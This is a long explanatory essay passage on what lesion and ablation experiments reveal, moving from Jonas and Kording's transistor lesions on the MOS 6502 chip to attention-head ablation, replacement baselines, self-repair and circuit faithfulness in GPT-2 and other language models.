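Neuroscientists can't look up what LIP does, because nobody has a wiring diagram of a monkey's brain that explains how it works. Engineers do have such a diagram for a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods, including lesions, to a simulated chip and compared the results with what engineers already know about it.

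### Disabling 3,510 transistors

The chip is the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the casing of several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the transistors connect. Their simulation tracks every transistor and wire accurately enough to run the original games.

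A transistor works like a switch. A voltage at its input lets current pass between two other terminals. A few transistors make a logic gate, and several gates make an adder, which sums two numbers. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to the adder and storing the result.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. They did not play the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no working controls.

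| Effect of disabling the transistor | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| stops all three games | 1,560 | 44 per cent |
| stops two games | 200 | 6 per cent |
| stops one game | 186 | 5 per cent |
| stops none | 1,565 | 45 per cent |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

### The Donkey Kong transistor

If removing one of the 186 transistors stops only Donkey Kong, Jonas and Kording suggest, not very seriously, that it might be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

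This is correct as a claim about difference-making. On an otherwise intact chip, disabling the transistor prevents Donkey Kong from starting but doesn't affect whether the other two games start. The intervention is also cleaner than any animal lesion, since there is no surgery, the chip doesn't recover, and every run gives the same result. The claim has the same form as "a gene for purple eyes", and it is true if the listener knows what the comparison is.

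But it poorly describes what the transistor does. Engineers designed the chip in the mid-1970s, years before Donkey Kong existed. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose disabling a certain transistor makes the adder give wrong answers only when a sum is above 127. While starting up, Donkey Kong calculates a sum of 130 and uses the result to find its next instruction, so it crashes. Space Invaders calculates no sums above 127 at this stage, so it is unaffected. Pitfall gets a wrong sum but uses it only to choose a colour, so it still draws a frame. The transistor does the same job in all three games, and the games differ only in how they use the adder before the first frame.

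In the 2016 preprint of *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude that transistors whose removal stopped only one game were "uniquely responsible" for that game. The published version has "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion tests. Even that holds only among the three games they ran.

### Gregory's radio

The psychologist Richard Gregory had made a similar point about radios long before. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a 2006 recording, he says that a radio may howl when someone removes a part, but that this doesn't make the part a howl suppressor. Removing it leaves a different system, in which every remaining part works in a changed environment. He thought many neurologists made this mistake when they assumed that a damaged brain area had been suppressing whatever symptom appeared after its loss.

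The part still makes a difference to the howling, but it doesn't follow that the part's job is to prevent it. Some parts do have that job, such as a car's silencer, without which the car roars. Because removing either the silencer or Gregory's radio part produces a noise, we can't tell from the noise alone whether a part's job is to suppress it.

Gregory's warning applies to the chip. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently on, instead of removing it. Some transistors connect a register, a small store for one number, to the wires that carry data around the chip. If such a transistor is stuck on, the register's contents can interfere with other data on those wires. A game could then fail even if it never used that register.

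This kind of result supports Grobstein's conclusion, quoted in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, that lesions can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour but not necessary for it. If Donkey Kong starts with a transistor stuck on, the rest of the chip is adequate for starting the game. If it doesn't start, the game may have needed the transistor, or the stuck transistor may have disrupted something else.

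The choice of baseline could also hide transistors that a game needs. If a transistor is already on whenever its state matters, forcing it on changes nothing, and it is counted among the 1,565 that seem dispensable. But forcing it off might stop every game. A lesion study that held each transistor off would therefore probably produce a different list of Donkey Kong transistors, even with the same chip and games.

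### Changing the set of games

Jonas and Kording say that their list is unlikely to generalise to other games. By their counts, it shrinks quickly as more games are compared. Across the three games, disabling a transistor stops a game in 3 × 1,560 + 2 × 200 + 186 = 5,266 cases, or about 1,755 per game. On average, a game shares 1,560 + 200/3 ≈ 1,627 of these transistors with any one of the other games, which leaves about 129 that the other game doesn't need. Comparing it with both of the others leaves 186/3 = 62 that neither needs.

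| Comparison | Average number of transistors that look special to a game |
|---|---|
| no other game | 1,755 |
| one other game | 129 |
| both other games | 62 |

So if Jonas and Kording had run only two games, just over half of the transistors that seemed special to one game would have lost that status when they added the third, though nothing about the chip would have changed.

A fourth game could shorten Donkey Kong's list further but not lengthen it, because a transistor comes off the list if the new game also needs it, and none can be added. The new game would probably have its own list, made up of transistors that now appear to do nothing. Some of the 1,560 might also stop being necessary for every game. The simulator's developers had supplied a fourth game, Asteroids, but Jonas and Kording kept the three that reliably produced images. Which transistors count as Donkey Kong's therefore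 depends partly on which games ran well in the simulator.

The results depend on the test as much as on the games. Removing a transistor that a game needs only when the player's character jumps has no effect on the first frame, much as the mice with faulty coats looked normal until they swam. If researchers required ten minutes of normal play, each game would need more transistors, and the lists of special ones could grow or shrink.

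### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists commonly use dissociations to argue that two abilities are separate. In a single dissociation, damage to area A impairs performance on task 1 but not task 2. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) explain in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that this pattern can't show whether the damage affected a specific process or impaired the patient in general, since the patient may do worse on task 1 only because it is harder.

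In a double dissociation, damage to A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to B harms task 2 and spares task 1. In the textbook example in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, and patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

This rules out the explanation based on difficulty. Suppose both tasks draw on one general capacity, with task 1 needing 6 units and task 2 needing 4. Damage that leaves a patient with 5 units harms task 1 and spares task 2. But no amount of damage to this capacity could harm task 2 and spare task 1, so something else must differ between the tasks.

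A double dissociation proves much less about what A and B are for. If the 186 transistors are split evenly among the three games, choosing one transistor from each of two games' lists gives 3 × 62 × 62 = 11,532 double dissociations. Each shows that two games use the chip differently while they start, but not that the chip has, for example, a Donkey Kong part and a Space Invaders part. Those two games both need at least 1,560 of the same transistors.

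*Systemic neuropsychology* notes a substantial literature showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed systems without separable components. Critics also object to treating a double dissociation as proof of one particular theory. For example, some patients move normally but have trouble with concepts of actions, and others have the reverse problem. Several researchers have concluded from this that such concepts are abstract symbols, separate from the brain's systems for movement. *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* argues that the dissociation counts only against the crude view that a concept is nothing more than a movement process, and isn't direct evidence that abstract symbols exist.

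Defenders of lesion studies can accept much of this. *From Action to Cognition* argues that the main achievement of these studies has been to split abilities into functional components, not to find specialised areas for them. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* discusses a patient, JB, who has a selective deficit in short-term memory for speech, and concludes that the logic of subtraction works at least for this kind of memory, though it may not for other abilities. Both claims are reasonable, and the chip experiment doesn't refute them. A dissociation is more informative when the tasks differ in one process that a psychologist has a theory about than when they are two video games, which differ in thousands of instructions.

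Zavaglia and colleagues also point out that removing a second part can undo the effect of removing the first. In the Sprague effect, damage to an animal's visual cortex impairs its vision, and later damage to the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain partly restores it. A researcher who tested only single lesions would miss this. They argue that, strictly, we must test every combination of intact and damaged parts to infer what each part contributes.

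Testing every combination is infeasible even for a simulated chip, where there are 2³⁵¹⁰ combinations. Testing every pair would take 3,510 × 3,509 / 2 = 6,158,295 runs for each game. Without such tests, we can't tell whether some of the 1,565 transistors that had no effect when removed singly can replace each other, like the two genes that can each keep an organism growing.

### Is a chip a fair test?

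One objection is that a chip is unlike a brain. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that the two are "not really comparable". In his view, a small group's failure to work out a chip doesn't mean that a whole field will fail to work out the brain after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. Jonas and Kording accept that brains are analogue, far more parallel, and the product of evolution, and that a typical neuron has vastly more inputs than a transistor. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

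At least one difference between brains and chips doesn't favour the critics. A brain can reorganise after a lesion, and this recovery made the motor cortex experiments very hard to interpret. A chip can't reorganise, but the results of removing its transistors are still misleading.

The objection is stronger against the broader claim about understanding. Jonas and Kording judge the methods by whether they recover a hierarchy of registers, adders and gates, but Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. If it doesn't, failing to find one in a chip tells us less about neuroscience. The narrower point about lesions doesn't depend on the chip resembling a brain. The inference from "damage here harms only this task" to "this part is for this task" fails on the chip, and one clear failure shows that it isn't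 valid in general, though not how often it fails in brains.

Critics can also say that Jonas and Kording damaged parts that were too small. Most lesion studies in mammals destroy whole areas, so disabling the console's entire graphics chip would have been a closer comparison. Jonas and Kording concede that such damage might roughly separate functions, but they don't think locating a function amounts to understanding it. They add that losing a single neuron can noticeably change the behaviour of a worm or a fly. I think the critics are partly right, because learning that the graphics chip produces the picture would be a modest but true discovery about what that part is for.

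Another complaint is that starting a video game is a bad choice of behaviour. Good experimenters pick tasks that isolate one process, as Newsome tried to do with the moving dots. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but that it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that uses only one aspect of the brain. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of careless lesion studies, but less so of the best ones.

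Finally, neuroscientists rarely rely on lesions alone. Jonas and Kording tried other methods too, but mostly one at a time. They found a few transistors whose switching rate closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the transistors they examined had no direct role in setting it. If disabling one of these also stopped a game, a researcher could combine the two results and mistake it for a brightness transistor. Adding methods therefore helps only if they test something more specific, as when stimulating MT shifted the monkeys' choices in the direction that recordings had predicted.

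The chip would allow a similarly specific test. Suppose an experimenter wrote 100 short programs, 50 that add numbers and 50 that only copy them, and found a transistor whose loss spoiled every adding program and no copying program. The experimenter could reasonably conclude that the transistor belongs to the adder. This conclusion also depends on the set of tasks, but here the tasks differ in an operation that the chip really performs. But, as Jonas and Kording admit, they could have searched for adders only if they had already known that the chip had them. A neuroscientist has to guess which operations the brain performs before designing tasks that separate them.

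## Attention heads in GPT-2: how the replacement value changes the result

Jonas and Kording disabled transistors by forcing them on, and forcing them off would probably have given a different list of important transistors. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a wider choice, because they can set a component's output to any value. In a language model, the same component can look essential or useless depending on the value they choose.

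GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A token with a higher logit is more probable. GPT-2 is a transformer, a kind of network that keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to these lists, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives every token up to that point a weight, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the current token's list. The other main components, called MLP layers, work on one token at a time. GPT-2 small, the smallest version, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all.

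Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification and generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's logit is 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

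### What an ablated head outputs

GPT-2 adds every head's output to the residual stream, so ablating a head means replacing its output with another value. Leaving the output out of the sum is the same as replacing it with zeros. Researchers mostly use one of four replacements, and each gives a different comparison, much as a geneticist can compare the purple allele with different alternatives.

| Replacement | What the head's output on this prompt is compared with |
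|---|---|
| zero | no output at all |
| the average over a set of prompts | the head's typical output on those prompts |
| its value on another prompt (resampling) | what the head would have output if it had seen the other prompt |
| the constant that does least harm | the best fixed signal the head could have sent |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a particular prompt. Zeroing removes both, while substituting the average removes only the deviation. So if a head has the same output on every prompt, substituting its average changes nothing. Such a head is at most a potential difference-maker among those prompts, in Waters' sense, but zeroing it may still impair the model's performance.

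A hypothetical attention head shows how much the results from two of these baselines can differ. Suppose the head outputs 6 when the first name in the sentence is the right answer and 4 when the second name is. A later component subtracts 5 from this output and adds the result to the first name's lead over the second. The rest of the model adds 2 to the right name's lead. The table shows the right name's lead in each case.

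| Head's output | Lead when the first name is right | Lead when the second name is right | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own value (6 or 4) | 3 | 3 | 100 per cent |
| zero | −3 | 7 | 50 per cent |
| the average (5) | 2 | 2 | 100 per cent |
| its value on a prompt of the other kind | 1 | 1 | 100 per cent |

Zeroing the head makes it look essential, because the model then always picks the second name. Replacing its output with the average makes it look modestly helpful, adding 1 to a lead of 2. Both results are correct. The model needs the head to output something near 5 because the later component always subtracts 5, but this need has nothing to do with working out which name is right. A head that output exactly 5 on every prompt would carry no information about the names, and zeroing it would still make half the answers wrong.

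The result also depends on the measure. The average lead is 2 both after zeroing and after substituting the average, so a researcher who reported only average leads would see no disagreement between the two baselines.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model. It deletes information that the component carried about the prompt, and it may insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. In the invented example, an output of zero acts as a very strong signal that the second name is right.

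They wanted to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, so they proposed using the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X; a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact model's prediction on a prompt X, M(X; a) is its prediction when the component always outputs a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. The expectation E averages over the prompts of the task. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less harm on average. A replacement drawn at random does the average of the harms of the values it might take, and an average can't be lower than the smallest of them. They find the constant by starting from the component's average output and adjusting it step by step to reduce the harm.

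Li and Janson compared the replacement methods on the indirect-object task for every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small. For the median component, using the best constant did 11 per cent as much harm as using zero, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as using the average. If they are right about spoofing, roughly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing came from the value put in its place.

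They also compared each method's ranking of the components with a ranking from prompts in which only the names had changed. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the best constant, about 0.83 for the average and for resampling, and 0.59 for zero.

The best constant still depends on the task. It can't carry information about a particular prompt, but it can carry whatever all the prompts share. Every answer in this task is a name, so the constant may help later layers favor names. The method therefore shows how well the model could do this task with a fixed signal from the head. It may understate what the head does in ordinary text, where the next word usually isn't a name.

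### Altered prompts and backup heads

Wang and colleagues had found that zeroing heads gave noisy results, so they replaced the heads' outputs with averages. They averaged over sentences with three different names, such as one in which Gary and Nora went to the store and Naomi bought the flowers. The original prompts always repeat one name, and averaging over them would have preserved information about the repetition, which the model uses to solve the task. The researchers also averaged within each template, so that each position always had the same grammatical role. Their knockouts therefore compare a sentence that repeats a name with a similar sentence that doesn't.

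Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found 26 heads that seemed to perform most of the task. Such a set of components is called a circuit. Some of these heads detect that a name has appeared before, and others make later heads attend less to the repeated name. Three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output, while two others lower its score. When they knocked out every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87 per cent of its usual lead for the right name.

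They then knocked out all three name movers at once, to see whether they had missed any similar heads. The lead fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads began to affect the output directly, and they labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

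The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same, and the backup heads apply the same rules as before to different input. So this isn't the kind of reorganisation that Mitchell suspects in gene networks.

The 87 per cent score can't show whether a circuit includes its backups. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that lower the right name's score, and it matched the full model at least as well. They therefore added a harder test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after the same heads are knocked out in both. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of its heads or whole groups with the same role. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart, or 87 per cent of the original lead. So the 26 heads don't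 fully explain the model's behaviour, even on this one kind of sentence.

### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

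The researchers used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer by replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers.

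There were two reasons. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more, as when layer 20 partly made up for the loss of layer 18. In others, late MLP layers that normally reduce the leading answer's logit reduced it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

In the second response, a later component stops counteracting the one that was removed, which is easy to mistake for help. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, explain it with an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reacts by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If researchers zero the early component, the later one subtracts nothing, and the logit falls by only 0.3x, as if something had replaced the other 0.7x.

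Rushing and Nanda studied single heads in several models, using ordinary text instead of one task. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads, especially in later layers. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

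Part of the repair came from LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, and no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

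Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the LayerNorm scaling factor shrinks by about 2 per cent, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the small rescaling offsets over a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

This repair depends on the replacement value. In one head they examined, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the LayerNorm factor shrank in 91 per cent of cases when the head's output was resampled, 99 per cent when it was replaced with its average and 100 per cent when it was set to zero. In another head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. They recommend either not replacing the output with zero or holding the LayerNorm factor fixed during the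 ablation.

Some of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer that normally counteract the head. In the language model Llama-7B, the strongest of these restored at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But different neurons did the repair on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

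Rushing and Nanda also questioned whether GPT-2's backup heads are really backups. On other text, these heads copy names while the main name movers are intact. They also start copying names on the indirect-object task if researchers give them the input that the name movers receive. "Backup" therefore describes what the heads do on one set of sentences, just as the Donkey Kong transistors were specific to that game only in a comparison of three games.

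Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair need not prevent researchers from finding circuits, because researchers often need to know only whether a head matters, not exactly how much. This is reasonable where the repair is partial, but it fails for the name movers, because removing the three most important heads at the end of the circuit reduced the lead by only 5 per cent.

### Scoring a circuit

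Researchers also use ablation to test whether they have found the right circuit, so a circuit's score depends on the ablation method. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared several versions of the test, including ones that replaced activations with values from another prompt or added random noise, and ones that measured logit differences or probabilities.

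Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, looked at a larger set of choices. An experimenter has to decide:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate a component's whole output or only one connection to a later component;
- what value to put in its place;
- which tokens to ablate;
- whether to damage a working run or repair a failing one;
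- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

A comparison of the methods in seven well-known papers found that no two had made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads.

Damaging a head and repairing it can give opposite results. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right name. Ablating one on a normal prompt has no effect, because the other still works. But if a researcher runs the model on an altered prompt, where both heads fail, and restores one head's normal output, the model produces the right name again. The researcher would call the head irrelevant in the first experiment and sufficient in the second. The two invented genes A and B gave the same pair of answers, depending on whether the other gene was intact.

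Miller and colleagues found that the scores of existing circuits were very sensitive to choices like these, and concluded that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. If the outputs of heads outside the circuit are replaced with their averages over three-name sentences, the circuit only has to distinguish the names, because the averages still contain the grammar. If those outputs are replaced with zeros, the circuit has to supply the grammar as well.

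Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of 1,000 connections for the indirect-object task under each method. The best circuit under their constants had 62 per cent less error than the best under averages and 88 per cent less than the best under resampling.

The replacement value also changed how good Wang's circuit looked. With the best constants, the search found a circuit of the same size with 29 per cent less error, so the original, which had been found by hand, looked fairly good. With each of the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 per cent less error, which makes the original look poor. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since Wang's group had studied the mechanism carefully and had probably found the important parts. This is plausible, but it assumes that the circuit was nearly right, which the scores were meant to test.

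### Benchmarks and baselines since 2025

One response to this confusion was *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits on the same tasks, with a public leaderboard and a private test set. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, the benchmark scores each method over a range of circuit sizes, so nobody has to pick one size in advance. The most successful entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable.

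A benchmark lets us compare methods, but the ranking may hold only for the ablation it uses. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested methods on MIB tasks, first with replacement values from other prompts and then with zeros. Some methods that did well in the first test did much worse in the second. The floor of one score also rose from 0 to about 0.5, probably because a value from another prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, while zeros leave it at chance between two answers.

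The choice between zero and the average matters much more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1 per cent of units most involved in grammatical agreement in seven models, and compared the damage under the two methods. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The first five models have average activations very close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same, while GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. The baseline therefore matters unusually much in GPT-2, the model researchers used for much of the early work on circuits. These results are for individual units, and a head's output might behave differently.

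In the same experiment, replacing the selected units with their averages lowered performance by 7.9 per cent, but replacing randomly chosen units in the same way lowered it by 5.8 per cent. Most of the damage therefore wasn't specific to the selected units, which is why such experiments need a control group.

"Zero this head" can mean two things in code, because the last step of a transformer's attention layer mixes the outputs of all its heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing one head's numbers before this step with the easy mistake of zeroing the corresponding numbers after it, which removes part of every head's output. On a copying task, the two methods' estimates of each head's importance had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

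Researchers increasingly report more than one baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, measures circuits by zeroing their components, then repeats its main experiments with averages in place of zeros. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, notes that papers often don't explicitly state the replacement value, the measure or the reference set of prompts.

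### Finding backups and explaining them

Newer methods can also find backup heads more systematically. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small by how much their ablation matters, first with the three name movers intact and then with them removed. With the name movers intact, a randomly chosen backup head had a 0.60 chance of ranking above a randomly chosen non-backup head, barely better than guessing. With them removed, the chance rose to 0.94. This is the same strategy as the yeast double deletions, and it works well if researchers already know which heads to remove first.

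Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a single explanation for self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely to have one. They place every replacement on one scale. Take two matched prompts with opposite answers. A dose of +1 leaves a component at its own value, −1 gives it the value from the other prompt, and 0 puts it halfway between. If m is the midpoint and Δ is the other prompt's value minus its own, a replacement value v has the dose

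λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

In the invented example, m is 5 and the two values are 6 and 4. Substituting the average gives a dose of 0 on every prompt. Zeroing gives 2 × 5/(−2) = −5 when the first name is right and 2 × 5/2 = +5 when the second is. So zeroing makes the head's signal five times as strong instead of removing it, and also reverses it on the half of the prompts where the first name is right. The right name's lead is 2 + λ, which gives the −3 and 7 in the table.

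Ahmad and colleagues tested four newer language models on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the total effect. They varied the dose in these neurons and measured how much 81 later neurons and similar units contributed to the answer. If a unit switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then rise as the signal weakens. For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which worked against the main neurons even in the intact model and opposed the answer less as the signal weakened. On this view, self-repair usually works like the component that stops subtracting 0.7x.

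The evidence for straight lines is decent but not conclusive. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range, but both new doses lay between the old ones. Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might fit as well. The line also fails beyond a dose of −1, where the response levels off, and zeroing can easily give a dose in that range. The tests covered only one task, at a single token.

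They also estimate a far smaller role for LayerNorm than Rushing and Nanda do, finding that it explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked. The two results may be compatible, because replacing a neuron's value with its value on a matched prompt need not shrink the residual stream, while removing a head's output usually does.

Ahmad and colleagues could apply their method to ten heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backup Wang found came from releasing opposition that was already present. This conclusion explains those seven heads better than the other three.

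*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that backup heads and opposing heads respond to different things. It removes ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, another small language model, one after another. With each removal the backup heads tend to contribute more and the opposition weakens, until almost none is left after the tenth. Cutting only the direct connections from these ten heads to the later ones still weakens the opposition, but the backup heads' contribution hardly changes or falls slightly. The backup heads must therefore respond to the loss through some indirect route. This is evidence against the simplest version of the account, in which every later head responds directly to the missing output. It doesn't refute the straight-line law, whose slope includes indirect routes.

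## Which lessons from genes and brains hold for network ablation

Wang and colleagues found their circuit in one trained network, using prompts from 15 sentence templates. A geneticist who had deleted genes in one strain of yeast grown in one medium would want to know whether the result held in other strains and media. Researchers have since tried other prompts and networks, retrained networks after removing parts of them, and compared removing a part with editing it.

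### Other prompts

Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a procedure that finds the names in the sentence, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. This procedure should fail if both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by inserting "Mary was happy" into the prompt about Mary, John and the drink. In a harder version, they also inserted "Mary sat on a bench", so that the right name occurs three times and the wrong one twice.

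When both names occur twice, GPT-2 small still gives the right name about eight times the probability of the other. The table shows the right name's average lead in logits.

| Prompt | Full model | Wang's circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| right name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, Wang's circuit performs better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the knockout procedure, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. In the original prompts only the wrong name occurs twice, so the circuit has connections that carry the second occurrence of the wrong name to the heads that detect repetition, but none that do this for the right name. In the new prompts both names are repeated, but those heads receive information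 only about the repetition that leads to the right answer.

Adding the missing connections (10 for the first version and 20 for the second) raised the circuit's lead to a little over three-quarters of the full model's. The new circuits kept all 26 heads, and a search through the rest of the model found no additional name movers. So the heads had the same roles on these prompts, but the original list of connections between them was incomplete.

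Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, report much less stability. They studied subject-verb agreement, in which the model should follow "The book on the table" with a singular verb. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in several templates, and measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. By that measure, Nainani's first new circuit scores 110/120 = 0.92 against the original. In GPT-2 small, Wu's templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

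If that is typical, a circuit averaged over many templates may describe none of them well, just as an effect averaged over many mouse strains may not describe any one strain well. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. Training a model to use fewer connections didn't clearly help.

Differences between the two studies could explain some of the disagreement. Nainani's prompts extend the original ones and keep most of their wording. Nainani's search for new connections also started from the old circuit, while Wu's method started from scratch on every prompt.

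The effects of ablation also depend on the size of the components removed. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers stay much the same across the prompts of a task, but they overlap so heavily between tasks that removing one damages other tasks as much as its own. Removing a circuit made of single neurons mostly damages its own task, but few of the neurons recur from prompt to prompt. A researcher who wants a component with a stable role across prompts may therefore have to accept that it also has roles in other tasks.

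A head can also stay in the circuit while the information it receives changes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the signals that make each head attend where it does, one prompt at a time. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2's circuits depended mostly on the order of the names, while those of Pythia-160M, another small model, depended on minor changes in wording. Across four languages, the same components took part in the task, but the signals between them often differed.

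Some of the apparent variation is noise in the method. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text, and compares the effect of rewording the instructions with that of tracing the circuit from a different half of the same data. In one model and task, circuits from the original and reworded prompts had a 75 per cent overlap in connections. Circuits from two halves of the same data had a 65 to 70 per cent overlap, and random circuits less than 5. Without the split-half figure, a reader might have attributed the 25 per cent difference to the rewording.

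### Other networks

Everyone who studies GPT-2 small uses an exact copy of the same network, which makes it rather like an inbred strain. Testing it on more prompts can't reduce the error that comes from differences between separately trained networks, just as testing more mice from one strain can't reduce the error that comes from differences between strains.

To see how much networks differ, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained copies of 26 kinds of small GPT-like model from different random starting weights. They trained 50 copies of each kind with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each kind the size of GPT-2 small.

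A gene sits at the same chromosomal position in every mouse strain, so geneticists know which one to delete, but the third head of layer 5 in one of these networks has no particular relation to the third head of layer 5 in another. To compare the networks, Bali and colleagues therefore matched each head with the head in the same layer of the other network whose attention weights were most similar on 100 prompts. Their stability score is the average similarity of these best matches, where 1 means identical.

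In one eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were the least stable in most of the models, and stability fell as prompts got longer. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, so separately trained networks seem to compute similar running totals in somewhat different ways. Training with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights, made heads more stable in the deeper models and hardly changed the models' performance.

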